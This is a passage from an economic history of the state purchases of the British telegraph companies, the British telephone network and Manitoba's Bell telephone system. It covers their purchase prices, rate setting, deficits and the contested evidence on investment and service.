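| | Early estimates | Final cost |
|---|---|---|
| Telegraph companies | £2.4 million (1866) | £5.85 million |
| Railway companies | £0.7 million (1869) | About £2 million |
| Repairs, rearrangement and new lines | £0.2 million (1868), £0.3 million (1869) | £2.2 million by 1873 |

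The total cost was about £10 million. In June 1868 the government had told Parliament to expect £3 million to £4 million, and in July it said the companies and railways could cost at most £6 million.

The formula explains much of the increase. Before investors began to bet on a state purchase, the Electric's shares had never sold for more than 14 times the annual dividend. The state paid £2.94 million for the company, about 25 times its dividend. Scudamore defended the terms by pointing out that profits were growing by at least 10 percent a year. At twenty years' purchase, the state would pay 2,000 now for a profit of 100. If that profit grew to 110 next year, even nineteen years' purchase would cost 2,090. His arithmetic was right, but he assumed the growth would last. George Goschen, a banker and MP, answered that a business earning 15 percent on its capital would soon attract competitors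 willing to accept less.

Recent profits also made the companies look more valuable than they were. Foreman-Peck attributes part of the rise in profits to the companies spending less on maintenance and ending their expansion after 1866. They may not have done this to raise the price, since the base year was almost over when they agreed the formula. Still, every pound they had saved on repairs that year added twenty pounds to the price. After the year ended, they had little reason to maintain wires they were about to hand over. The Post Office later spent more than £500,000 repairing the deterioration from 1868 and 1869.

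The railways cost so much because most of the wires stood on their land. The telegraph companies' leases had almost 24 years left on average, after which a railway could raise the rent or start its own telegraph business. Scudamore admitted he had not known the terms of these leases when the bill passed its second reading. Twenty years' purchase is the value of a permanent income at 5 percent interest, and nearly a third of that value comes from income more than 24 years in the future. By this rough calculation, about £1.5 million of the £4.7 million paid to the three main companies was for profits after the average lease would have ended. The state then compensated the railways for their rights over the same period, along with other losses.

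Ministers were also in a hurry. Both parties had promised to nationalize the telegraph, and Disraeli's government wanted to finish before the general election of 1868. Between 25 and 30 interests had petitioned against the bill, but after it went to a committee of MPs, the government settled with all but one. Their lawyers then dropped their opposition, which left nobody to cross-examine Scudamore, so two committee members, Goschen and a railwayman named George Leeman, did it themselves. When Leeman accused Scudamore of shutting the petitioners' mouths, Scudamore replied that they were "perfectly welcome to speak".

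#### The savings bank money

Scudamore's extensions soon cost more than Parliament had voted. The Post Office ran a savings bank and was supposed to pass its deposits to the National Debt Commissioners, who invested them in government debt. Scudamore held back about £800,000 of deposits and other postal receipts and spent it on telegraph lines.

The affair became public in 1873. Nobody accused Scudamore of taking money for himself, and Jevons thought Scudamore and his colleagues had expected a large profit to justify everything. Even so, a civil servant had spent, without Parliament's consent, more than the original estimate for all the new lines. The Postmaster General, William Monsell, resigned, and Lowe moved from the Treasury to the Home Office. Scudamore left the Post Office in 1875 and went to work on the Ottoman Empire's postal service. In 1876 a committee of MPs reported that it still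 had no satisfactory explanation of why the extensions had cost so much more than planned.

### Cheaper telegrams and more of them

Prices fell at once. In 1872 the Post Office examined 7,000 telegrams from large cities and found an average charge of just over a shilling, compared with two shillings and twopence under the companies' tariff. The *New Statesman* reports a smaller fall, of one-third. The Post Office sample may exaggerate the saving, because messages from large cities probably travelled further than most, and a uniform rate reduced long-distance charges the most.

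The number of telegrams rose from about 6.5 million in 1869 to 19.3 million in 1874–75 and 26.5 million in 1879–80, but not all of that growth was due to the state. Traffic had grown by about 16 percent a year between 1855 and 1866, and at that rate it would have reached some 14 million by 1874–75 and 30 million by 1879–80. Growth that fast rarely lasts as an industry matures, so these projections probably overstate what the companies would have achieved. Still, the comparison suggests that the purchase brought several years of growth forward and had a much smaller long-run effect on traffic than the totals imply.

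The number of telegraph offices rose by about two-thirds, from 3,381 in 1869 to 5,572 in 1874, counting railway stations in both years. A popular claim that it rose from about 2,000 to almost 5,600 is misleading too, because it includes stations only in the second number. The increase was most visible in London, which went from 95 offices to 334 within the first year. The Post Office also put new offices in suburbs and villages, while the companies had crowded theirs into city centres.

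Newspapers got the best bargain. By 1876 the Post Office was carrying 220 million words a year for them, at an average of fourpence per 100 words. The twopenny rate for extra copies made sense within one town, where a messenger could deliver the second copy, but clerks often had to transmit the text again for newspapers in other towns. Scudamore had proposed charging the full rate for each town, but withdrew the proposal when the newspapers objected. The service to six newspapers in Hull brought in £320 a year and cost £1,055. One Glasgow newspaper described provincial newsrooms as ankle deep in rejected telegrams. Officials put the annual loss on press messages at £20,000 in 1876 and at least £300,000 in 1893.

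### The deficits

Scudamore had promised a net revenue of £200,000 to £360,000 a year, enough to pay the interest on the purchase. The table shows the revenue left after running costs but before interest. The first two revenue figures are from Jevons and the others from Meyer.

| Year | Telegrams (millions) | Net revenue before interest |
|---|---|---|
| 1870–71 | 9.9 | £303,000 |
| 1874–75 | 19.3 | £37,000 |
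| 1880–81 | 27.3 | £451,000 |
| 1884–85 | 33.3 | £274,000 |
| 1886–87 | 50.2 | £88,000 |
| 1889–90 | 62.4 | £290,000 |
| 1905–06 | 89.5 | −£13,000 |

In December 1875, Jevons called the purchase a financial blunder. Scudamore had assumed that 55 percent more traffic would raise costs by 33 percent. Between 1871 and 1874, traffic grew by 81 percent and running costs by 110 percent. Jevons blamed the difference between letters and telegrams that he had described in 1867. The state had also raised the salaries of the companies' staff and employed more supervisors, in proportion to the work, than all the companies together. He suspected that a proper commercial audit would show an annual loss of nearly half a million pounds, including interest.

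Jevons's figures make the decline look steeper than it was. For the first two years the Post Office charged maintenance to its capital account, which understated the early running costs, so part of the later rise came from a change in bookkeeping. Jevons also boasted that his estimate for the extensions had been at least 25 times more accurate than Scudamore's, but did not mention that he had estimated the price of the companies at less than half what they cost.

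He was right about the labour, however. In 1876 an official calculated that an average telegram cost eight or nine pence to handle. Clerks and messengers accounted for six and a half of those pence. Rent, wires and instruments accounted for one or two, and only this part of the cost could be spread over more telegrams.

Better management helped for a while. Between 1876 and 1880 the Post Office cut its telegraph staff by 8 percent while traffic grew by 17 percent, which suggests it had been overstaffed. From 1879–80 to 1883–84 the telegraph covered the interest on its bonds in full, despite the high purchase price. Meyer, who had reason to blame the price, concludes from this that the price did not cause the later losses.

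In March 1883 Dr. Cameron, an MP for Glasgow, persuaded the House of Commons to demand that the telegram rate be cut to sixpence, against the government's wishes. He argued that any profit above the interest was a tax on communication, and that most offices had so few messages that their clerks could easily handle more. Clerks in the small offices did have time to spare, but the lines between large cities were already near capacity. The Post Office spent £500,000 on wires and other preparations and hired some 1,200 people before October 1885, when the new rate of sixpence for twelve words, including the address, took effect.

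After the price cut, traffic rose by half and net revenue fell by two-thirds. By 1889–90 net revenue was slightly above its level before the cut, but wage increases then pushed it down. Telegraph employees had votes and strong unions, and MPs pressed their claims on successive governments. By this time the telephone was also taking business away. By March 1906 taxpayers had paid about £4.5 million in interest that telegraph earnings had not covered.

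### Waste or a chosen subsidy

Meyer treats these losses as what happens when politicians run a business. The *New Statesman* hardly mentions them and counts the purchase as a success because it brought the telegraph to people who had none. Some defenders at the time described the loss on press messages as a deliberate bonus to newspapers, like the cheap postage newspapers got in Canada and the United States.

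In 1868 Parliament chose a uniform rate and village offices after Scudamore had assured it that they would pay for themselves, so it did not knowingly choose a subsidy. They did not pay for themselves, and from 1873 the Treasury could refuse a new office unless local people guaranteed the cost, though it did not dare close existing ones. Parliament chose the sixpenny telegram more deliberately, since ministers had told MPs that it would lose money. The newspapers kept their rates because Parliament did not act when successive Postmasters General wanted to raise them.

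Jevons would have objected even to an openly chosen subsidy. He asked why taxpayers should pay for other people's telegrams when they did not pay for other people's bread, and he complained that someone had telegraphed for a clean pocket handkerchief. Scudamore had wanted people to use the telegraph for such everyday purposes. But a low uniform rate helped brokers and bookmakers as much as villagers, and a grant for rural offices would have widened access for less public money.

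Jevons also feared that the telegraph's losses would prevent any new state enterprise for a generation, including the parcel post he had wanted since 1867. The Post Office began carrying parcels in 1883.

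## Britain's telephone, from licences to purchase, 1880–1912

The telephone reached Britain in 1877, seven years after the Post Office bought the telegraph, and threatened the telegraph revenue that was supposed to pay for the purchase. Over the next 35 years the Post Office sued the telephone companies, licensed them, competed with them and finally bought the last large one.

### The Edison case

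In 1879 two companies opened exchanges in London, one using Alexander Graham Bell's patents and the other Thomas Edison's. The government sued the Edison company for infringing the Post Office's monopoly. The Telegraph Act of 1869, which created that monopoly, defined a telegraph to include "any apparatus for transmitting messages or other communications by means of electric signals".

The company replied that Parliament could not have meant a machine that nobody had yet invented. The telegraphs of 1869 broke and restored a current to make clicks, while the telephone carried a voice by a new process. The physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, supported the company in a sworn statement, *Legal Testimony, William Thomson (Lord Kelvin), January 20th, 1880*. He explained that he had not intended the very general definition of "telegraph" he wrote for an encyclopedia to cover Bell's or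 Edison's instruments.

In December 1880 the court ruled for the government in *Attorney-General v Edison Telephone Company of London*. Justice Stephen accepted that no legislator in the 1860s had been thinking of telephones, but held that Parliament had chosen words broad enough to cover later discoveries in sending information by electricity. He also relied on the purpose of an earlier Act, passed in 1863, which let telegraph companies open streets, put up posts and fix wires to roofs. He reasoned that it would be absurd for a company's powers and duties to depend on how its wires carried the message.

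That argument makes sense for digging up a street, since a trench is the same whatever runs through it. But the telephone companies never got the power to dig. *The Development of the Telephone in Europe* (Webb, 1910), a telephone engineer's case against public ownership, says they promoted several bills to obtain it and the government of the day opposed each one. The companies were therefore subject to the telegraph monopoly but had none of the rights Stephen had used to explain the law.

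### Licences, royalties and limits

After the judgment, neither side could run a telephone service alone, because the companies held the patents and the Post Office held the right to transmit messages. The Bell and Edison companies, which had merged by then, agreed not to appeal in return for a licence that ran for 31 years from January 1, 1881, and carried a royalty of 10 percent of gross receipts. Because the royalty was charged on receipts instead of profits, a company that took in £100 and spent £80 on running costs owed £10, half of what it had left.

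Early licences confined each company to a circle of four or five miles around the centre of a town. The Post Office dropped this limit in 1884, after criticism in Parliament and the press, and the companies began to build trunk lines between towns. They still needed permission from local councils and private owners to place wires. The London County Council would not let them lay cables underground, so they strung wires over the roofs.

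Companies competed vigorously but briefly. BT Archives' *Private and municipal telephone companies* (2008) describes a London firm, the Globe, that charged £10 a year, half its rival's price, and deliberately caused faults on the rival's wires where they crossed the Globe's building. The rival, which was larger, bought the Globe in 1884. In 1889 the main companies proposed to merge, partly because their patents were about to expire. The government objected that the licences did not provide for a merger, so one of the companies, the National Telephone Company, absorbed the others. According to Grace's Guide, its chairman was already reassuring investors about the price the Post Office would pay if it bought the company.

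### The state takes the trunk lines

In 1892 the Post Office agreed to buy the company's trunk lines. It paid £450,000 and completed the transfer in 1897. BT Archives attributes the change of policy mainly to complaints about poor service and the mass of overhead wires in towns. Webb believed officials had noticed long-distance calls taking business from the telegraph.

Whatever the motive, the purchase left the company able to offer only local service by itself, and its customers depended on a competitor for every call to another town. Webb thought that keeping the trunk lines would have made the company almost impossible to challenge. He added that the company believed it had been promised protection from local competition in exchange, which officials later denied. The agreement mentioned no such promise.

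### Competition from town councils

Glasgow's council led a campaign against the National Telephone Company from 1893. An official inquiry in 1897 sided with the company, because the council had complained of bad service while refusing to let the company lay the underground cables that would have improved it. Parliament nevertheless passed an Act in 1899 that let councils run telephone systems and gave the Post Office £2 million to compete with the company in London. Webb says the Act's main purpose was to reduce the company's value before the state took over its business.

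Of 1,334 councils, 60 seriously considered running a telephone service, 13 applied for licences and six opened one. Tunbridge Wells sold its system to the company in 1902. Glasgow spent more than £360,000 on its system and sold it to the Post Office for £305,000 in 1906, after turning down a higher offer from the company. Brighton and Swansea sold soon afterwards, and Portsmouth's system passed to the state in 1913. BT Archives blames underestimated costs, low charges, outdated equipment and a rich, experienced opponent.

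Only Hull's system lasted. The council there threatened to make the company remove its underground cables, and the company agreed to connect the two networks free of charge. Webb dismissed the Hull system as an annex that depended on the company's larger network. But Hull's survival suggests that the other councils' systems suffered from having no such connection, and not only from the incompetence Webb saw in the councils. In Glasgow, for example, the council's subscribers could not ring the company's customers.

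London avoided that problem because in 1901 the Post Office and the company agreed to connect their systems, charge the same rates and stop duplicating each other's wires. Newspapers called the deal a betrayal because they had expected a price war. By 1910 the two systems had more than 160,000 telephones between them, and callers could use them as one network.

### Buying the National Telephone Company

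The company's licence made no provision for what would happen after it expired on December 31, 1911. The company would then lose the right to operate, and half a million telephones would stop working. Herbert Samuel, the Postmaster General, later told Parliament that the government could have extended the licence, built a second national network and left the first unused, or bought the company's plant (Hansard, 1911). The government decided in 1905 to buy the plant.

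Samuel rejected an extension because it would have left an essential monopoly "in private hands, uncontrolled". He did not address the possibility of a new licence with controlled prices. Janson and Yoo quote the historian Robert Millward, who attributes European public ownership partly to governments' unwillingness to regulate private monopolies from a distance. But Samuel was willing to regulate Atlantic cable companies in this way. By 1913 he had put a clause in their licences that let the government order lower rates, subject to appeal.

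The 1905 agreement set much harsher terms than those given to the telegraph companies, which had received twenty years' profits. The telephone company would get only the value of its plant where it stood, with nothing for goodwill (the value of an established business beyond its physical property), past or future profits, or the compulsory nature of the sale. There were small exceptions for private wires, which needed no licence, and for Brighton and Portsmouth, where the company's licence ran until 1926. The Post Office could also refuse plant that did not meet agreed specifications or did not suit its needs.

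The two sides could not agree on a value, so a court, the Railway and Canal Commission, set it. Papers Past's *Claim for £20,000,000* reports that the judges started from the plant's construction cost and subtracted depreciation. The company claimed £20,924,700 and the court awarded £12,515,264. Both sides appealed, then settled. According to Hansard (1913), the final price was £12,470,264, and the company gave up its claim for £122,000 in legal costs.

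The state paid 40 percent less than the company asked, or about £25 for each telephone. Samuel said the award was also 30 percent below what the stock market had expected. The licence's end date explains most of the difference from the telegraph purchase. In 1868 the government was buying a permanent business from owners who could refuse to sell, but the telephone company could not keep operating after its licence ended in 1911.

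### Did the Post Office hold back the telephone to protect the telegraph?

Webb thought that a desire to protect the telegraph governed the Post Office's whole policy. The lawsuit, the royalty and the early limits on distance all fit his view. In an introduction to Webb's book, the former MP Harold Cox adds that the Post Office counted the telephone royalty as telegraph revenue until about 1909.

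Webb found it odd that officials did not welcome a shrinking telegraph business, since it was losing money. Samuel's 1911 speech suggests an explanation. Short-distance telegrams, especially those within a town, had been the most profitable, and the telephone replaced them. The Post Office was left with long-distance messages that often cost more to send than the sixpence it charged.

Protecting the telegraph is a good explanation for the Post Office's restrictions in the early 1880s, but a poor one for its policy after it took over the trunk lines in 1896. It charged threepence for a call of up to 25 miles and sixpence for up to 50. The average trunk call brought in 5.9 pence, slightly less than the cheapest telegram, and the caller got an answer at once. An owner determined to save the telegraph would have charged more. By 1910 the Post Office was also earning £320,000 a year from the royalty,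 which gave it a reason to want more telephones.

### Did the company stop investing?

A company that must hand over its network on a fixed date has to judge each new cable by what it will earn before then and what the buyer will pay for it. Suppose 200 people in a district want telephones and another 200 probably will within ten years. With a long licence, the company would lay a cable for 400, because opening the street twice is expensive. With only two years left on the licence, the spare half would earn the company almost nothing, and the buyer might argue that it was worth less than it cost. The company would do better to lay a cable for 200, even though the next owner would then have to dig up the street again.

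Webb predicted this in 1910, writing that the 1905 terms discouraged spare capacity and that the Post Office would inherit a congested system and a long period of bad service. Three years later Samuel told the Commons that the expiring licence had "to no small extent" arrested the company's development (Hansard, 1913). The company's plant was full, with practically no room for growth. The Post Office found no spare wires in Dublin and many other places, and Samuel also reported a shortage of cable and exchange space in many districts (Hansard, 1913).

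Webb opposed the purchase and Samuel carried it out, so their agreement carries some weight. But both had motives for giving this account, since Webb wanted to discredit the terms and Samuel needed someone to blame for delays.

The growth figures are more favourable to the company. The number of telephones in Britain, including the Post Office's own, rose from 200,000 in 1901 to 600,000 in 1911. In 1906, the first full year after the agreement, it rose by 53,212, or 13 percent. But these figures imply that growth then clearly slowed, to an average of about 30,000 to 42,000 telephones a year until the middle of 1911. The totals are rounded, however, and the recession of 1908 may account for some of the slowdown.

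The company could connect new customers by using up its spare wires, so growth in subscribers does not prove that it was still building for the future. The evidence fits a company that kept selling telephones while letting its spare capacity run down. The 1905 agreement probably limited the damage. Without it, the company would have expected nothing for its plant and had no reason to maintain it. The agreement also let the Post Office lay underground cables and rent them to the company. Wallsten's finding of fewer telephones under licences of this kind is consistent with this account.

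### The first years under the state

The Post Office took over on January 1, 1912, and complaints soon followed. Hansard (1914) records an attack on the service by Charles Goldman, an MP who ran an unofficial committee on the telephone. His committee surveyed 2,500 of London's largest users. Of more than 1,000 who replied, 60 percent thought the service had got worse and 13 percent thought it had improved. People with a grievance were more likely to answer, and the survey covered only London. Goldman's figures for delays are stronger evidence, because the London figure came from the Post Office. A new subscriber waited 18.5 days in London, 40 in Manchester and 51 in Birmingham, compared with four in New York.

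Goldman also said that spending on development had fallen from £1.9 million in 1906 to £990,000 in 1912–13. The comparison may be unfair, because the later figure seems to leave out trunk lines. Samuel had put spending on exchanges at about £1 million and on trunk lines at a little under £500,000.

Samuel blamed the congested plant, a shortage of skilled workers, and storms that had kept 3,000 men on repairs for weeks. He had hired 1,350 more staff in London and said complaints there had fallen by nearly half. He also suggested that he constantly heard praise for the network's previous owner.

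The table compares growth before and after the purchase. The last row uses figures from Hansard (1931).

| Period | Who ran most of the network | Change in telephones | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1901–1911 | The company | 200,000 to 600,000 | About 12% |
| 1912–13 | The state | 28,113 more | 4% |
| 1919–1931 | The state | 830,000 to 1.98 million | About 7.5% |

The network reached its first million telephones around 1922, when the state had been in charge for ten years. In 1931 a defender of the Post Office told the Commons that the first million had taken 40 years and that almost another million had been added in less than nine. He credited the state with the difference, although the 40 years included its first ten in charge. The Post Office added far more telephones a year in the 1920s than the company ever had, though from a much larger base. Growth rates usually fall as a network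 gets bigger, so the table does not show that the company would have done better.

International comparisons are also inconclusive. In 1913 Britain had one telephone for every 65 people. The United States, where private companies ran the telephone, had about one for every 11 or 12, and Germany, where the state had run it from the start, had one for every 56.

#### Prices and capital

Large customers paid more under state ownership. The Port of London Authority's charge rose from just over £10 a telephone to £14, apparently because the law did not let the Post Office give large users a discount. Samuel promised a general revision of rates, but the war delayed it. The Post Office raised charges sharply in 1921 to cover higher costs and cut them in the 1930s to attract more subscribers.

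The Treasury did not gain much at first either. In 1912–13 the telephone service made a profit of about £303,000 after interest, less than the royalty alone had brought in two years earlier. Godfrey Collins, an MP who supported state enterprise, made this comparison, but he admitted that changes in the accounts made an exact one almost impossible.

Parliament had to authorize each sum for the Post Office's new lines, and the Treasury controlled its release. According to RTÉ, Samuel planned in 1913 to spend £3 million on new plant within a year and to ask Parliament for another £10 million. That year he also told MPs that rising Post Office profits had largely spared the Chancellor from raising taxes. A private company could have kept such profits to build exchanges.

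This arrangement did the most harm after the Second World War. The government put housing, exports and defence ahead of telephones, and several hundred thousand people waited for a line. From 1948 the Post Office could require new residential subscribers to share a line with a neighbour. Private companies would also have struggled to get cable and equipment, but the waiting lists lasted long after the shortages ended.

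Parliament gave the Post Office more control over its own income in 1961 and turned it from a government department into a public corporation in 1969. Its borrowing still counted as government borrowing, so the Treasury kept limiting it. In 1981 Parliament split the telephone business from the post to form British Telecom. The government sold just over half of the company to private investors in 1984, partly so that it could raise money for new exchanges without adding to the public debt.

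### Research under the Post Office

Critics in 1914 complained that the Post Office neglected research. One MP pointed out that AT&T had 550 engineers and scientists at its headquarters and that Britain had nothing comparable. But the Post Office had recently laid an improved telephone cable to Belgium, which Samuel called the longest of its kind under the sea. In the 1920s it set up a research station at Dollis Hill in northwest London.

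An engineer there, Tommy Flowers, spent much of the 1930s studying how to use electronic valves (vacuum tubes) in telephone exchanges. Most engineers thought valves too unreliable to use in large numbers, but Flowers had learned that they seldom failed if left on. During the war he used that knowledge to design Colossus, an electronic computer with about 1,600 valves that helped codebreakers at Bletchley Park read messages between German commanders. His team had the first one working by the beginning of 1944, and ten were in use by the end of the war.

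Colossus shows that a government telephone department could employ engineers as good as any in the world. It is weaker evidence about the telephone service, because the codebreakers needed a few machines urgently and cost hardly mattered, while the Post Office had to equip thousands of exchanges on a budget set by the Treasury. The government also kept Colossus secret until the 1970s, so the Post Office could not openly build on it.

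The Post Office Electrical Engineers Journal (1956) listed electronic switching among the projects under way and looked ahead "without misgivings". In 1962 the Post Office and its manufacturers opened an all-electronic exchange at Highgate Wood in north London. It overheated and was unreliable, and the Post Office soon abandoned it.

Privately owned AT&T also struggled to make exchanges fully electronic. It tested an electronic exchange in Illinois in 1960, but the model it put into regular service in 1965 used electronics for control and still connected calls through metal contacts. However, AT&T had already installed crossbar, a better generation of mechanical exchanges. The Post Office had mostly skipped crossbar in the hope of going straight to electronics, so after Highgate Wood it had to keep ordering Strowger equipment, a mechanical system invented in the United States around 1890.

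Post Office engineers kept producing advanced designs. In 1968 they opened one of the world's first digital telephone exchanges, in west London. But replacing the old electromechanical Strowger exchanges across the country took far longer, and the last one closed in 1995, eleven years after privatization.

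## Manitoba buys out Bell because it cannot regulate it, 1906–1912

Britain's government could wait for the National Telephone Company's licence to run out, but the Canadian province of Manitoba could neither end the rights of its main telephone supplier, the Bell Telephone Company of Canada, nor set the company's rates. So in January 1908 the province took over Bell's business there and set the rates itself.

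The most detailed account is *Government Telephones* (1917) by the Toronto economist James Mavor, who opposed public ownership in general. Mavor claims to be as impartial as possible, but AT&T's Bell System subsidized the book. He also relied on privately collected data without saying who collected it. Still, he reprints testimony, speeches and accounts at length, so readers can judge much of the evidence for themselves.

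### Why the province could not set Bell's rates

Canadian provinces control local works, but the federal Parliament can remove a work from their control by declaring it to be for the general advantage of Canada. Parliament chartered Bell in 1880 and made that declaration about its works in 1882. The Privy Council in London, then Canada's highest court of appeal, later held that Bell did not need Toronto's consent to put wires in the city's streets. Federal control of Bell would also have been an obstacle to a provincial law fixing its charges.

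The federal government had the power to regulate Bell and began using it in 1906, when new legislation let its Board of Railway Commissioners set rates for use of the national network, according to Winnipeg Regional Real Estate News' *Private vs. public telephones*. Manitoba had allowed municipal exchanges since 1899, but without any right to connect to Bell's long-distance lines. The *Manitoba Free Press*, an opposition newspaper, saw the federal legislation as an alternative to the province's plans, because a town could run its own exchange, connect it to those lines and pay what the Board thought fair.

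Bell's customers in Manitoba therefore had a regulator, but it answered to Ottawa. The province asked Ottawa to amend Bell's charter so that the province could expropriate the company's property, and Ottawa refused. Because the province could not regulate Bell, it had to buy the company if it wanted to control rates. Even with the power to regulate, though, ministers might not have settled for regulation.

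### The promise to halve rates

Winnipeg businessmen had complained about Bell's prices as early as 1885, when they met its manager to demand lower rates and he offered them service for $50 a year, according to Winnipeg Regional Real Estate News. Dissatisfaction was growing by 1905, and the Manitoba Grain Growers' Association strongly supported a public system, according to Muir's *A History of the Telephone in Manitoba* (1965). Mavor thinks politicians stirred up the issue to win votes, since both parties wanted a popular cause that was less divisive than compulsory schooling. Both accounts can be true, because politicians can win votes with a grievance only if it is already fairly common.

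In November 1905, Premier Rodmond Roblin called the telephone a natural monopoly and promised service at cost to labourers as well as merchants. His attorney general told the legislature that rates could be "cut in two" and still leave a good profit. Bell argued that each telephone costs more to serve as an exchange grows. The attorney general called this "fallacious," but American figures later supported it. An expert hired by the government toured the province telling farmers that most of them could have a telephone for $12 a year.

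Roblin first wanted the province to build the long-distance lines and municipalities to run the exchanges. In December 1906, a ballot asked people whether their own municipality should own and operate its telephones. Most voters across the province said yes, but most municipalities voted no. Roblin won the 1907 general election but still could not find enough municipal partners, so he adopted the opposition's plan for the province to own everything. A timeline from the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives, a left-leaning think tank, wrongly describes the 1906 vote as a referendum on buying Bell's assets.

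Roblin's government approached Bell in March 1907. In September it began building a rival exchange in Winnipeg, paid for from a $1 million bond issue. It could not expropriate Bell, so its best means of pressure was the threat of a taxpayer-backed competitor. Bell's president, Charles Sise, came to Winnipeg in December and said that he did not fear the competition or want to sell, but he sold before the end of the month. Winnipeg Regional Real Estate News' *Bell returns to Manitoba* suggests that the election and the new exchange had convinced him the company was no longer welcome. According to Muir, Roblin told a reporter that the purchase would save several million dollars by avoiding a second network.

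### What the province paid

Manitoba agreed to pay Bell $3.3 million for a system with 14,042 telephones, or $235 each. Bell took payment in provincial bonds that would have sold for only 92 or 93 percent of their face value, so the real price was nearer $3.05 million, or about $217 a telephone. Britain paid the equivalent of about $120 a telephone four years later. The networks differed, since Manitoba also got long-distance lines, and officials counted 30 to 40 percent of the plant as spare capacity for future customers. Bell was also in a stronger legal position than the British company, because its charter had no expiry date.

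That may also be why Bell kept building, since it could expect either to keep its new lines or to be paid for them. It had invested $1.36 million in Manitoba by the end of 1905, when it had 6,224 subscribers. Over the next two years, while ministers openly planned to compete with it, Bell spent about another $1.7 million and more than doubled its subscribers.

People in Manitoba argued for years about whether the price was fair. The province's engineer valued the plant at $3.21 million after depreciation. In 1915 officials of a new government, whose party had always called the price excessive, revalued the plant and concluded that the province had paid $802,336 more than the plant would have cost to build. Neither valuation was disinterested. Mavor opposed the purchase but defends the price, though his book had Bell money behind it. He is more convincing when he argues that overpayment did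 not cause the later losses. Interest on $800,000 at 4 percent is $32,000 a year, while the system lost $153,000 in 1911 by the government's own figures.

### How ministers set rates below cost

Roblin promised to keep politics out of the business. He appointed three experienced Bell managers as telephone commissioners, with F. C. Paterson as chairman. They had formal power to set rates, but in practice the cabinet decided. The table shows what a Winnipeg subscriber paid per year.

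| Service | Bell's rate, still charged in 1908 | From April 1909 | Proposed in December 1911 | From July 1912 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business line | $50 | $50 | $48 for 100 calls a month, then 2 cents a call | $60 |
| Home line | $30 | $25 | $48 | $30 |
| Home line shared by two | $24 | $18 | Abolished | $25 |

The surplus that let ministers cut rates in 1909 existed because the accounts left out wear on equipment. A line that costs $1,200 and lasts twelve years loses $100 of its value every year, but the owner pays nothing to replace it until it wears out. Paterson put the average life of telephone plant at twelve years and wanted to set aside at least 6 percent of its cost annually, but the government did not let him set aside anything. It also counted some repairs as new investment and paid for them with borrowed money. A fast-growing network consists mostly of new equipment, so for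 a few years these practices did not cause a cash shortage.

In February 1909 the minister of public works cited "magnificent financial results" and announced the cuts, which lowered the farmers' rate from $24 to $20. Paterson later testified that this was the government's decision, that he could not say he had advised it, and that he would like to restore the old rate. The attorney general interrupted to say that the government did not propose to do so.

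A rough calculation shows why Paterson was worried. By 1911 a mile of rural line cost $200 to build, and rural lines averaged about one subscriber per mile. Interest at 4 percent came to $8 a year and depreciation at 6 percent to $12, which used up the farmer's entire $20 annual fee and left nothing for operators, repairs or the exchange.

The cabinet had good political reasons to accept this. Farmers decided elections, and they noticed a lower bill at once, while the cost fell on taxpayers several years later. Construction may also have followed the electoral calendar. The *Free Press* reported that crews unloaded several carloads of poles at the village of Woodridge just before the 1910 election and took them away within two weeks of the vote. Mavor repeats the story but admits that he could not verify it.

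In 1911 the commissioners spent what they thought necessary to bring the plant up to standard and charged all of it against revenue, which turned the surplus into a loss. Mavor believes they did this to force the government to act. He also recalculated each year's result with repairs charged to revenue and depreciation at 6 percent.

| Year | Published result after interest | Recalculated by Mavor |
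|---|---|---|
| 1908 | $168,915 surplus | $11,916 loss |
| 1910 | About $70,000 surplus | $65,536 loss |
| 1911 | About $153,000 loss | $219,183 loss |
| 1913 | $30,265 surplus | $61,842 loss |
| 1914 | $56,067 surplus | $43,576 loss |

His case is strong for the early years, when the government allowed nothing for depreciation, but weaker after 1912. In 1913 the system set aside about 4.8 percent of the plant's cost for depreciation. He would have set aside 6 percent, and that difference accounts for the whole gap between the published surplus and his loss. The telephones were losing money that year if the plant would last about 17 years, as his rate implies, but not if it would last about 21. His headline figure of a million dollars lost by the end of 1914 includes $350,000 for writing off part of the purchase price.

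### More telephones, especially on farms

Low rates and fast construction did bring in subscribers. The system had 29,748 telephones by the end of 1910, more than twice as many as when the province bought it, and 7,030 of them were rural. By the end of 1914 it had about 46,000. Growth averaged 28 percent a year until 1910 and less than 12 percent afterwards, once the province had slowed construction and raised rates.

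Sources disagree about how many subscribers the telephone system gained in its first year of public ownership. Muir reports 6,000 in one place and 2,158 in another, and the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives reports a 25 percent increase, which would be about 3,500. General rate cuts came in April 1909, although the Centre says that rates fell in 1908. The commissioners' first rate change, in February 1908, was a 25 percent increase for doctors, dentists and nurses.

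Mavor calls the expansion "highly creditable" but denies that it needed public ownership. At the end of 1914, Manitoba had 95 telephones per 1,000 people. Two years earlier, privately run systems had reached 127 in Minnesota, 141 in Kansas and 171 in Iowa. But settlers had been farming those states for much longer, so the comparison is weak evidence of how many farms Bell would have reached in Manitoba. Bell's growth just before the sale is better evidence for his view, although nobody knows how much of its new plant was meant for the countryside.

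### The royal commission of 1912

In December 1911 the commissioners proposed to charge Winnipeg businesses by the call and to nearly double the price of a home line. Paterson argued that Winnipeg subscribers made more than twice as many calls as those in cities that charged by the call. Under a flat rate an extra call cost the caller nothing, so light users paid for heavy ones. The cabinet approved the new rates and the public was furious. Ministers now said they knew nothing about telephones and had relied on the commissioners' advice. Janson and Yoo describe later rate increases in the United States, under the Post Office, as unpopular too.

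Two business groups in Winnipeg investigated and agreed with much of what Paterson had said. Both criticized the 1909 rate cut and the lack of a depreciation reserve, and accepted that the system needed more revenue. They also thought its running costs were too high.

The government appointed a royal commission in January 1912. Its three members were a judge, a Winnipeg man named G. R. Crowe, and R. L. Barry, a telephone specialist from Minneapolis. They heard 234 witnesses and first recommended postponing the new rates, which the government then abandoned. According to Mavor, their final report blamed the telephone commissioners for keeping poor accounts and buying too much land and too many supplies. The system had 162,763 poles in stock, nearly enough to rebuild every pole line it had put up in four years. The royal commission also recommended a separate account for replacing worn-out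 plant.

They did not blame the ministers. The government had told them to examine only how the telephone commissioners ran the system, and its majority in the legislature voted down an opposition motion for a wider inquiry. This left a serious gap, because the cabinet had cut the rates and refused the reserve. But Mavor goes too far in clearing the commissioners of almost everything. He says they had surplus poles because a minister had made them buy from a client in financial trouble. The 1908 advertisement he cites for that purchase was for 25,000 poles, less than a sixth of the stock three years later.

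#### A regulator between ministers and rates

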